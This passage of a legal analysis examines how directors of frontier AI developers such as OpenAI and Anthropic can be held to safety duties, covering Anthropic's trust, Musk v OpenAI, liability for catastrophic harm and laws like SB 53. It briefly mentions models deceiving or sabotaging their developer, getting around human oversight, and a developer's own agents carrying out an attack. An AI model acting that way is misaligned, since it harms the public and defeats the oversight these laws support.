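The memorandum of October 2025 should make enforcement easier for California. If OpenAI released a model after the safety committee had refused approval, the attorney general could point to the broken commitment without addressing what anyone believed about the risk. The memorandum has a clause on disputes, but its parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so members of the public have no obvious way to use it.

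Neither state appears to have gone to court over these commitments. Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit relies on laws that he could also have used against a developer not controlled by a charity. Private campaigners have also targeted companies rather than directors. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

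Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation that has abused its powers. Revoking the charter of a company worth a trillion dollars would be so drastic that directors probably do not worry about it much.

An attorney general who can negotiate commitments can also relax them. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes to the 2025 agreement because its structure was making a share offering difficult (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Voters elect the attorney general in both states, so the outcome might depend on who held office at the time.

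#### Musk v OpenAI

Elon Musk tried, as a donor, to enforce OpenAI's mission. He had helped found the nonprofit and given it tens of millions of dollars. In 2024 he sued, arguing among other things that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it by pursuing profit.

A donor who has made an unconditional gift usually cannot sue over how the charity uses it, so Musk needed to show that his gifts to OpenAI came with binding terms. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, and called it a toss-up whether there was a trust. But she let the claim go to trial, so she did not rule out such claims by donors.

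The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether a donor with a timely claim could enforce the mission. The case still provided some information through Kolter's testimony about the safety committee.

Musk also owned a competitor. If judges let donors sue more freely, the donors most able to pay for a long case against a frontier developer might include people who would profit from slowing that developer down.

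### Replacing the board without a lawsuit

A shareholder with enough votes can replace the directors. At OpenAI and Anthropic, an appointing body, meaning an entity that can choose or remove a developer's directors, holds this power on behalf of the mission and can use it without proving that anyone breached a duty.

If the safety team's report in the release case reached the OpenAI Foundation, the Foundation could install a new board within days, and that board could cancel the release and sue the old directors. The demand requirement would not matter, because the company itself would be suing. The Foundation could do all this simply because it disagreed with the old board's judgment, even if it accepted that the directors were sincere. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be removing themselves.

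#### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

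The board clearly had the legal power to act, but the employees could leave and take most of the company's value with them. At the time, OpenAI's employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. *Amoral Drift* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and others who are essential to a developer and own a stake in its future profits. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders but not from superstakeholders, so both companies will probably drift towards profit.

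This explains the speed of Altman's return well, though money may not have been the employees' only motive. The board had given them almost no explanation. If the board had published evidence that Altman was hiding a dangerous test result, some employees might have taken its side. Nobody can know how many, and a future board would face the same uncertainty.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

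Anthropic designed its trust before any such crisis. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined them in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five.

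The trustees can elect and remove four of the seven directors through a single Class T share, which carries no right to dividends. They also receive advance notice of certain important actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model in the version of the charter in force just before the share offering.

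This trust serves a purpose, whereas most trusts benefit named people. Its trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic responsibly balances the three interests in section 365(a). John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, explained its terms on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees may ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

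Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, public since 26 October 2026, that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to do it, or choose new directors who would.

Their control of the board also depends on filling the seats. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned as a director in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, so the trust did not have the majority it was entitled to. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

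The trust will probably matter more later. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if the company that holds the co-founders' votes has fewer than three co-founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. No other holder would then have a guaranteed majority of the general votes.

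#### Who supervises the trustees?

Suppose the trustees learn of the safety team's estimate in the release case and do nothing. According to Morley and his colleagues, the trust can be enforced by the company or by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. But the company's board wants to release the model, and the shareholders stand to gain $2.5 billion on average, so neither seems likely to sue. *Amoral Drift* makes the same objection more generally, saying that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company but presumably not trustees who allow an unsafe, profitable strategy.

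An attorney general could fill this gap if the trust were a charity. But the designers relied on a Delaware statute for noncharitable trusts, so the attorney general probably has no similar role.

The trust would also have difficulty enforcing the balancing duty in court. Its one share is far less than 2% of the company and, without economic rights, is unlikely to be worth $2 million under section 367, so the trust would need ordinary shareholders to join it. This is a minor weakness as long as the trustees can replace directors, which is quicker than suing them.

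The remaining check is the annual vote in which trustees decide whether to keep each other. They can use it to remove a trustee who never turns up, but it is less useful if all five share the same mistaken view of the risk. Publicity might help, because Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust that will give outsiders some account of what the trustees think.

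#### The power to end the trust

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers defend this as a safeguard for shareholders because the arrangement is untested. The required majority has risen as the trust gained power over more board seats. Anthropic believes this lets the company correct early mistakes while making the trust harder to undo as the stakes rise.

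Fried thinks it is the best feature of the arrangement. In a 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, he and Idan Reiter argue that people appointed to guard a company's mission can hurt both its investors and the mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors whom it could not easily remove. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

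The two authors see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who thought Altman could not be trusted with safety lost their seats, and he stayed. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's trustees are likely to behave more moderately because they know that investors can remove them, and so "they can't go too far".

The Ben & Jerry's example is weaker than it looks because the licence dispute cannot account for all of Unilever's loss. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 because investors disliked its attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. By Fried and Reiter's count, only three companies have tried this kind of arrangement, too few to show a general rule. Investor pressure to moderate helps only if the guardians are wrong. If the trustees were right that a profitable model was too dangerous to release, a threat from investors would make them back down when their power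 was most needed.

Investors also probably no longer control the decision. Fried was speaking in June 2026, before Anthropic published its plan to give the co-founders 50.1% of the general vote. Thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from a separate class of shares and depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Those employees will not keep the money from that stock, but their charities will receive more if the share price rises. OpenAI's staff defeated the board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and would also have a formal vote.

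## Why diffuse and unrealised harm is hard to bring within a director's duty

A shareholder who owns enough stock and survives the preliminary hearings could still lose because of the kind of harm she is complaining about. Judges developed directors' duties mainly in cases where money had gone missing from a company. They fit badly with a diffuse risk, meaning a chance of harm spread over many people, most of whom have no legal tie to the company. The difficulty comes from four propositions:

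1. Directors owe their duties to the company.
2. Anyone claiming damages for a breach must show that the company lost money.
3. In a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on other people.
4. Before the catastrophe the company has lost nothing, and afterwards it may be unable to pay.

Together, these four propositions mean a board can expose the public to a large risk without anyone having a useful claim against the directors for breach of duty. All are broadly right, with exceptions.

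### The company's loss

Directors owe their duties to the company. PBC directors must weigh the public's interests, but section 365(b) stops members of the public from suing to enforce that duty. A director who personally commits a tort, such as fraud, can be liable to the victim, but voting for a release at a board meeting will rarely be a tort.

The need to show a loss has more exceptions. In England and Delaware, a disloyal director may have to give up the profit she made from her disloyalty, even if the company gained from it too. Suppose the chief executive who hid the power-grid test from his board was due a $50 million bonus for launching the model by March. The company could try to recover the bonus even though it had earned $5 billion from the release. A director who was merely careless usually has no such profit to give up, so the company has to prove a loss.

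A court may not treat the risk itself as a loss, even if a claimant argues that a 0.5% chance of losing $500 billion costs the company $2.5 billion on average. The House of Lords rejected a similar argument in Law Society v Sephton (2006). Accountants had carelessly approved the books of a solicitor who was stealing from his clients, which exposed the Law Society's compensation fund to claims. The time limit for suing the accountants depended on when the Law Society suffered damage, and the judges held that it suffered none until a client claimed on the fund. A developer that might one day have to pay for a catastrophe seems to be in much the same position. Even a judge who priced the risk would probably set the $5 billion gain against it.

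### Making the company pay for harm to others

Tort law can pass some of the public's losses back to the company. If victims could sue for everything they lost, and the company could pay, then a director who cared only about shareholders would have to take the whole $5 trillion into account.

Armour and Gordon (2014), writing about banks after the 2008 financial crisis, explain in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* why liability works badly when losses spread through the economy. Courts generally let people recover lost income only if it results from physical harm to them or their property. After an oil spill, a beachfront hotel with oil in its swimming pool can claim for income lost while it is closed, but a hotel several streets inland cannot claim for guests frightened away by television pictures of the spill.

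The English case of Spartan Steel v Martin (1972) applied this rule to a power cut. Contractors had carelessly cut a cable, leaving a factory without electricity for over 14 hours. The factory recovered the cost of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on it, but nothing for four more batches it could have melted during the power cut. Under the same rule, if attackers used a developer's model to black out a city, the developer might have to compensate patients whose ventilators stopped, but not shops that only lost a week's sales.

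Political pressure can make a company pay more than the law requires. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP agreed to compensate people whose losses were purely economic. Armour and Gordon think it probably did so because American officials had hinted that it might lose its drilling licences. By the end of 2013, BP had recorded $42.7 billion in costs from the disaster.

BP could afford that. The developer in the release case is worth $500 billion, a tenth of the harm it might cause, so victims would not be compensated for the other $4.5 trillion. Its shareholders would lose their shares but keep their houses and savings, because limited liability means they don't have to pay the company's debts.

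This problem hardly arises in smaller disasters. A catastrophe that only just met California's threshold for property damage would cost $1 billion, or 0.2% of the company's value. If the courts made the company pay in full, its shareholders would bear all the harm, and a director looking after them would have good reason to prevent it. Shareholders' interests diverge from the public's when the harm exceeds what the company must or can pay, so directors' duties protect outsiders least against the worst catastrophes.

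### The release case, worked through

The calculation assumes that the company is liable for all the harm, up to everything it is worth, and that its shareholders keep the $5 billion gain whether or not a catastrophe follows.

On the safety team's estimate, shareholders can expect to be $2.5 billion better off, because their average loss is half of the $5 billion gain.

The expected harm to outsiders is $25 billion. The company would pay them $500 billion after a catastrophe, but the expected value of that payment is $2.5 billion, which leaves them $22.5 billion worse off on average.

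Society as a whole can expect to be $20 billion worse off. The compensation does not change this total, because it only moves money from shareholders to victims.

The break-even risk for shareholders is their $5 billion gain divided by their possible $500 billion loss, or 1%. For society as a whole, the possible loss is $5 trillion, so the break-even risk is 0.1%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Average result for shareholders | Average result for everyone together |
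|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $4.75 billion gain | $2.5 billion gain |
| 0.5% | $2.5 billion gain | $20 billion loss |
| 2% | $5 billion loss | $95 billion loss |

If the risk is between 0.1% and 1%, a director who honestly pursues the company's success has a reason to release the model, although people as a whole would be better off if she did not.

These are only averages. A board may reasonably dislike a small chance of ruin more than the average suggests, and many people would refuse to treat deaths as a sum of money. Changing the assumptions would also move the shareholders' break-even point:

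| Change | Risk above which shareholders lose on average |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| A catastrophe also wipes out the $5 billion gain | 0.99% |
| Worried customers reduce the gain to $4 billion | 0.8% |
| Courts make the company pay only $100 billion | 5% |
| The company pays $100 billion and its damaged reputation costs it another $150 billion | 2% |
| The company must buy $1 trillion of insurance, at a premium equal to the average payout | 0.33% |
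| The company must buy $4.5 trillion of insurance on the same terms | 0.1% |

Reputation matters most when liability is weak. If the company has to pay out everything it has, losing customers cannot make its shareholders any worse off.

These shareholders would have little reason to buy ordinary insurance, because a $5 trillion catastrophe would ruin the company even if the insurer paid the first $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could change the board's decision by making the company pay for the danger in advance. At a 0.5% risk, $1 trillion of cover would cost $5 billion, the whole gain from release. But it is doubtful that any insurer could promise to pay such a sum, or would know what to charge for it.

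#### Limited liability

A smaller company would have more reason to gamble. If a start-up worth $20 billion could earn the same $5 billion from the same model, its break-even risk would be 25%, because its shareholders would have much less to lose. Economists have long regarded limited liability as a source of excessive risk because shareholders keep the gains from a gamble but bear only part of the losses.

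Legislators could make shareholders bear more of the loss. Armour and Gordon note that many American states imposed "double liability" on bank shareholders until the 1930s. *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions* (Romano, Enriques and Macey, 2019) proposes a modern extension of shareholders' liability. If shareholders in the release case had to pay up to another $500 billion after a catastrophe, their break-even risk would fall to 0.5%, the same as the safety team's estimate. But investors might then be less willing to fund the company. Armour and Gordon mention historical evidence that unlimited liability for British bank shareholders may have made credit scarcer.

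### Shareholders who own other companies

The calculation so far assumes that shareholders own nothing but the developer. Many shares in large listed companies belong to funds that also invest in hundreds of other businesses, and a catastrophe would damage those too. Suppose the developer's shareholders would lose $1 trillion on their other investments. That adds an average loss of $5 billion, so release would leave them $2.5 billion worse off instead of $2.5 billion better off. If directors had to consider those investments, some of the harm to outsiders would come within their duty.

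James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, tried to persuade a Delaware judge that directors owe a duty to consider the harm their company does to shareholders' other investments. He relied on press reports that Meta had put its users' attention ahead of their safety. One reported that Meta's own research had found that using Instagram more worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. McRitchie argued that Meta had profited at the expense of the wider economy, and therefore of its own diversified shareholders. Institutional investors held 75% of its publicly traded shares, but Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company and had about $67.6 billion invested in it, so he had a reason to put Meta first. McRitchie suggested piloting the wider duty only at companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

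In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the claim. Delaware directors owe duties to the corporation and "its" stockholders, which he took to mean people in their capacity as investors in that one company. He thought this principle was so basic that no earlier judge had needed to state it. He had no power to change it because Delaware Supreme Court decisions such as *Revlon* depended on it. Directors could still consider harm to the economy where it affected their own company, since a pariah company would struggle to create lasting value.

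Laster also doubted that the change would be an improvement. He cited an article by Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, which points out that competing companies could please the investors they share by producing less and charging more. That would make the investors' portfolios more valuable but leave the public worse off. The effect on AI is harder to predict, because investors who owned several developers might want them to race less, which could reduce the danger as well as raise prices.

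He took externalities seriously but thought regulation was the way to deal with them. Delaware is a small state, and companies that disliked strict duties could incorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did that year.

The claim failed because McRitchie was wrong about whose interests the directors had to serve. Meta's exculpation clause did not affect the result. Laster accepted that if McRitchie had been right about the duty, the directors might have acted in bad faith by pursuing the wrong aim.

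Jeffrey Gordon, Armour's co-author, responded in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). He agreed that judges cannot force a board to consider its shareholders' other investments, but argued that the board may choose to. He pointed out that boards already do so when they take risks that suit a diversified investor but not someone with all her savings in one company.

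A company can also write a wider duty into its charter. Laster drafted sample clauses in his opinion, one of which relied on section 141(a), as does OpenAI's mission-only clause. His remarks were not necessary to the decision and he worded them cautiously, but they give some support to the view that a charter can redirect directors' duties.

Even if McRitchie had won, his rule would have protected people only to the extent that harming them reduced the value of share portfolios. Under it, a catastrophe that killed a million people in a country with few listed companies might have counted for less than a fall in American bank shares.

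### Pension savers and creditors

In McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme (2023), two academics in the main pension scheme for British university staff wanted to sue the directors of its trustee company, partly because the fund held fossil fuel investments without what they considered an adequate plan to sell them. The Court of Appeal refused to let the claim continue. The academics had not shown that the trustee company itself had lost money. The company looked after the fund for the scheme's members, so a bad investment would ordinarily reduce the fund and not the company's own wealth. The academics could instead have sued the company for breach of trust.

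A saver whose pension fund owned shares in an AI developer would be further still from the decision to release a model. If she proved that the trustee had managed the fund badly, she might get the fund to change what it owned or how it voted. But she would have no claim against the developer's directors, who owe their duties to the developer.

Creditors have had more success. BTI v Sequana (2022) concerned AWA, an English company that faced a bill of uncertain size for cleaning up a polluted American river. AWA was still solvent in May 2009, when its directors paid a €135 million dividend to its parent, Sequana. The clean-up cost more than they had expected, and AWA became insolvent nearly ten years later. BTI, which had taken over AWA's claims, argued that the directors should have considered creditors' interests as soon as there was a real risk of insolvency.

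The Supreme Court held that a real risk of insolvency was not enough to trigger the duty to consider creditors' interests. The company had to be insolvent or close to it, or an insolvent liquidation or administration had to be probable. A 0.5% chance of ruin, or even a 20% chance, falls far short of that. The people a model might injure are also not yet creditors. The duty would become useful after a catastrophe, when it could stop directors from paying out money that victims would need.

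Ferran and Schilling de Carvalho (2025), in *Reconciling Shareholder Primacy and the Interests of People and Planet*, read Sequana as confirming that English company law strongly favours shareholders. They contrast the "proper regard" that directors must give to creditors near insolvency with the weaker "have regard" that section 172 requires for employees, communities and the environment. Delaware's supreme court set a later threshold in Gheewalla (2007), holding that creditors can bring derivative claims only when the company is actually insolvent.

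### Systemically important companies

Armour and Gordon want the directors of some financial firms to be liable for taking careless risks that could cause systemic harm, meaning very large losses spread through the economy. They argue that this liability would benefit most of those firms' shareholders.

They imagine a bank whose shares are worth $1 million. Its manager owns half, and diversified investors own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank, so the bank's shareholders gain about $200,000 on average. But if the bank fails, other share prices fall by 10%. The diversified investors can therefore expect to gain about $100,000 on their bank shares and lose $1 million on their other shares.

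The bank's share price would still rise. Diversified investors suffer the wider losses whether or not they own shares in the bank, so they are better off owning some and sharing in its profits. A high share price at an AI developer is therefore no evidence that its diversified shareholders benefit from the risks it takes.

Armour and Gordon propose requiring an independent board committee to review risks that could cause systemic harm. Directors would be liable for negligence in overseeing those risks, whereas liability under the existing duty of oversight requires bad faith and mainly concerns illegality. An exculpation clause would not protect them. They would risk losing roughly what they had earned from the job, and insurance could not cover all of it. Shareholders could sue once the firm had suffered a significant loss, without waiting for it to go bankrupt.

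#### Would the argument cover AI developers?

Armour and Gordon limit their proposal to financial firms. A nuclear plant or an oil well can also cause enormous harm, but some of that harm is physical, so tort law covers part of it. A bank's collapse can itself trigger wider losses, so governments have a reason to rescue the bank, which weakens its incentive to avoid failure. After an oil spill, officials are more likely to threaten the company than to rescue it.

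An AI developer is like an oil company in some of these ways. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the weapon would cause physical injuries, and the disaster would then bankrupt the developer. But the developer in the release case can pay for only a tenth of the harm, so its shareholders have the same reason to gamble as a bank's. Armour and Gordon also mention faulty software as a possible source of purely economic losses outside finance. If thousands of hospitals and businesses depended on one developer's models, its sudden closure could itself do widespread damage, and a government might well rescue it.

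Others doubt that company law is suited to this job. Omarova (2017), in *Bank Governance and Systemic Stability*, argues that the main American ideas about what companies are for leave too little room for the interests of society as a whole. A reply to Armour and Gordon on LexBlog accepts personal liability but would increase it at firms whose connections let them do more damage. For an AI developer, that might mean counting the businesses that rely on its models. Schwarcz (2016), in *Misalignment*, goes further, setting out a model statute to create a "public governance duty" at systemically important firms.

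It is also unclear who would sue under Armour and Gordon's rule. They admit that investment funds have little incentive to restrain a dangerous firm, because clients compare each fund with its rivals, which would suffer in the same crash. They expect private claimants and their lawyers to enforce the duty. But if directors risked only their earnings, lawyers working for a share of the proceeds might find few cases worth bringing. Armour and Gordon say they are much surer of the problem than of their solution.

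### Proving the risk

Even if directors had to consider the public's losses, a claimant would need to prove how dangerous the release was. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.05% would conclude that release was good for everyone, while one who put it at 2% would conclude it was bad even for shareholders. AI researchers' estimates differ by more than that. In many cases, the dispute between the experts would therefore matter more than whose interests count.

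Experience would not settle the dispute quickly. If every release carried a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, a developer could release 138 models and still have an even chance of never causing one. Its directors could then point to a long and genuine safety record.

After a catastrophe, the claimant would have to prove that the directors' breach caused the company's loss. If the directors had never opened a safety report, the claimant would need to show that they would have stopped the release after reading it. The claimant would also have to connect the model to the harm. If a criminal had used the model to plan an attack, the company's lawyers would argue that he could have used a rival's model or worked out the plan himself, and that he was responsible for his own crime.

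A deliberate crime by someone else does not always end a defendant's liability. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable because careless supervision was likely to lead to exactly this kind of damage. A safety report that had predicted the criminal's method would help a claimant make the same argument. Causation would be simpler if the developer's own agents had carried out the attack, as they did at Hugging Face, because there would be no human attacker to blame.

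After a catastrophe, hindsight may make it hard for a judge to believe that 0.5% was ever a reasonable estimate, or that anyone could have thought the risk worth taking. In Gagliardi v Trifoods (1996), Chancellor Allen, who also wrote the Caremark opinion, warned of a "stupefying disjunction" between what directors earn and what they could owe if judges held them liable for business losses. A director paid $500,000 a year could face a claim for $500 billion, so even a tiny chance of liability might make her refuse every risky project.

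Armour and Gordon reply that judges' hindsight may be useful for systemic risks. If the whole industry is careless, what its members thought reasonable at the time is a poor guide to how careful they should have been. Their cap on what directors would pay also answers much of Allen's objection.

### Stopping the release before the harm

A claimant who sued before the release would not have to prove that the company had lost money, because judges can grant an injunction to prevent a breach of duty. The injunction's terms need not be as vague as those the judge rejected in ClientEarth v Shell.

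A city resident who sought an injunction because the model might injure her would normally have to show that the injury was likely, so a 0.5% chance would probably not be enough. A shareholder would have to show that the directors were likely to breach their duty, and a breach could be almost certain even if a catastrophe was very unlikely. But if the board is honest, well informed and pursuing the company's success, releasing the model is probably not a breach. An injunction removes the need to prove a loss, but it does not widen the directors' duty.

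The shareholder would also need a temporary order blocking the release, because the company could otherwise release the model long before a trial. An English judge would ask whether she had a serious case, whether money could later make up for a wrong decision on the order, and which side a wrong decision would harm more. The second question would favour her, since the directors could never repay the company $500 billion. The judge could also consider the public interest, so outsiders' losses might affect whether the judge grants the order, even though they are not part of the directors' duty.

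However, to get a temporary order, an English claimant normally has to promise to compensate the company if she later loses at trial. If a six-month delay cost the company $1 billion in sales, she could owe it that amount. Delaware courts can require a similar guarantee. Few people would take that risk to protect their own shares, and a charity probably could not afford to.

The shareholder would be safer asking for a narrower order. If the shareholder could prove that the chief executive had hidden the power-grid test, the judge could order the company to give the board the result and have the board vote again before the release. That might take a week, and nobody would have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

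## Replacing the belief test with an objective duty or personal liability

Instead of relying on the duties directors now owe their company, lawmakers could require developers to take specific precautions, punish executives personally, or rewrite the general duty. A company can also bind its own board more tightly through its charter. These options differ in what someone would have to prove and whether they could prove it before a catastrophe.

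### False statements under SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from making materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose or how they manage those risks. It excuses a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

A statement has to pass both parts of that test. Suppose the developer in the release case announces that its tests found no serious danger, and the director who wrote the announcement thinks the safety team's 0.5% estimate is absurd. Her sincerity would protect her under section 172 but would not be enough to protect the company under SB 53. California's attorney general would first have to show that the announcement was misleading, and the safety report would help him. The company would then probably have to show that the announcement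 was reasonable despite the report.

The test also catches the opposite case, in which an executive repeats a reassuring test result that he privately believes is wrong. If the result does turn out to be wrong, his statement may have been reasonable on the evidence, but he did not make it in good faith.

The exception was added late. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it among amendments that also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

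These rules govern what a developer says about a danger. A company that truthfully announced a 0.5% chance of catastrophe could still release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require a developer to reduce even a substantial risk it has found. A bare probability estimate is also very hard to prove false, so the rules work best against false claims about tests and safeguards.

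### A duty to keep one's promises

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The good-faith exception covers only statements, not breaches of the framework. To establish a breach, the attorney general therefore has to prove what the framework required and that the company did not do it, but not what anyone believed.

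That is a big advantage over a belief test, but the two sides can still disagree about what the framework means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it had complied. OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested the model could not, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

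The framework at issue in that dispute was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as the one that SB 53 requires. Not For Private Gain calls the new document narrower and weaker, and points to four differences:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, according to the coalition |
|---|---|---|
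| Critical capabilities | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Has specific responsibility for judging dangers and safeguards | Does not have the same responsibility |
| Models used inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

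The comparison is broadly fair, though the newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, does contain commitments. It says the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It also covers some internal use, where a model might get around human oversight. But OpenAI largely decides what is acceptable, and a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is harder to break than a promise of named ones.

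OpenAI does not appear to have answered the coalition directly. When it published the document, four months before the criticism, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. This explains why there are two documents but also supports the coalition's point, since the attorney general can directly enforce only the less demanding one. He could still use the Preparedness Framework indirectly, because if OpenAI publicly claimed to be following it when it was not, that could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

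SB 53 gives a company a reason to promise less, though customers and staff may push it to promise more. A company that promises an outside test of every model breaks the law if it skips one, but a company that promises only to consider outside tests can comply without ever having one. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that developers write the standards by which others grade them.

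The penalty is also small. In the release case, $1 million is 0.02% of the $5 billion that the company would earn.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of SB 53, including the two-part exception for statements. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act does not give private citizens a right to sue.

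Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The audits should make broken promises easier to prove, because the evidence will no longer depend on leaks or the company's own account. However, the auditor checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a modest framework could pass easily.

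One remedy would be to set a minimum for what developers promise in their frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would have regulators write standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A regulator could then object if a framework was too weak, as well as if a developer breached it.

The EU's AI Act already goes further than the American statutes. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning dangers that could spread widely through society. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks this duty intentionally or negligently, so a sincere but careless company can be liable. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

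None of these penalties falls on directors personally. OpenAI's framework names two subsidiaries, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, as responsible for complying with the California law and the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but the framework does not make its directors liable for fines.

The statutes can still make it harder for directors to claim ignorance. SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter (except anyone accused in a report). Those reports could support a shareholder's oversight claim, as could any breach of a specific statutory duty that the directors knew about.

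### Personal liability for bankers

Britain tried personal liability after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators fined only one executive at HBOS, a large bank that had needed a rescue. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, was meant to end this. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, a regulator can punish her, even if she acted honestly, by showing that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they *had* taken reasonable steps, but dropped that requirement before it took effect.

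Carlos Abarca's case shows how the test could apply to a technology company. He was chief information officer of TSB when it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, which disrupted services for millions of people. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main supplier properly, or got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The regulator did not have to prove that he expected the move to fail. Under a similar rule, the executive responsible for containing an AI developer's agents could be liable if she accepted an engineer's word that a test environment was secure without having anyone check it.

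Parliament also made it a crime, under section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, for a senior manager to make a decision that causes a bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the bank to fail, and that her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in her position.

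An AI version would have to replace the bank's failure with harm to the public, and it would still involve some inquiry into belief. The director who thought the safety team's estimate absurd might say she was unaware of any real risk, although the report on her desk would make this hard to believe. Prosecutors could also act only after the catastrophe had happened.

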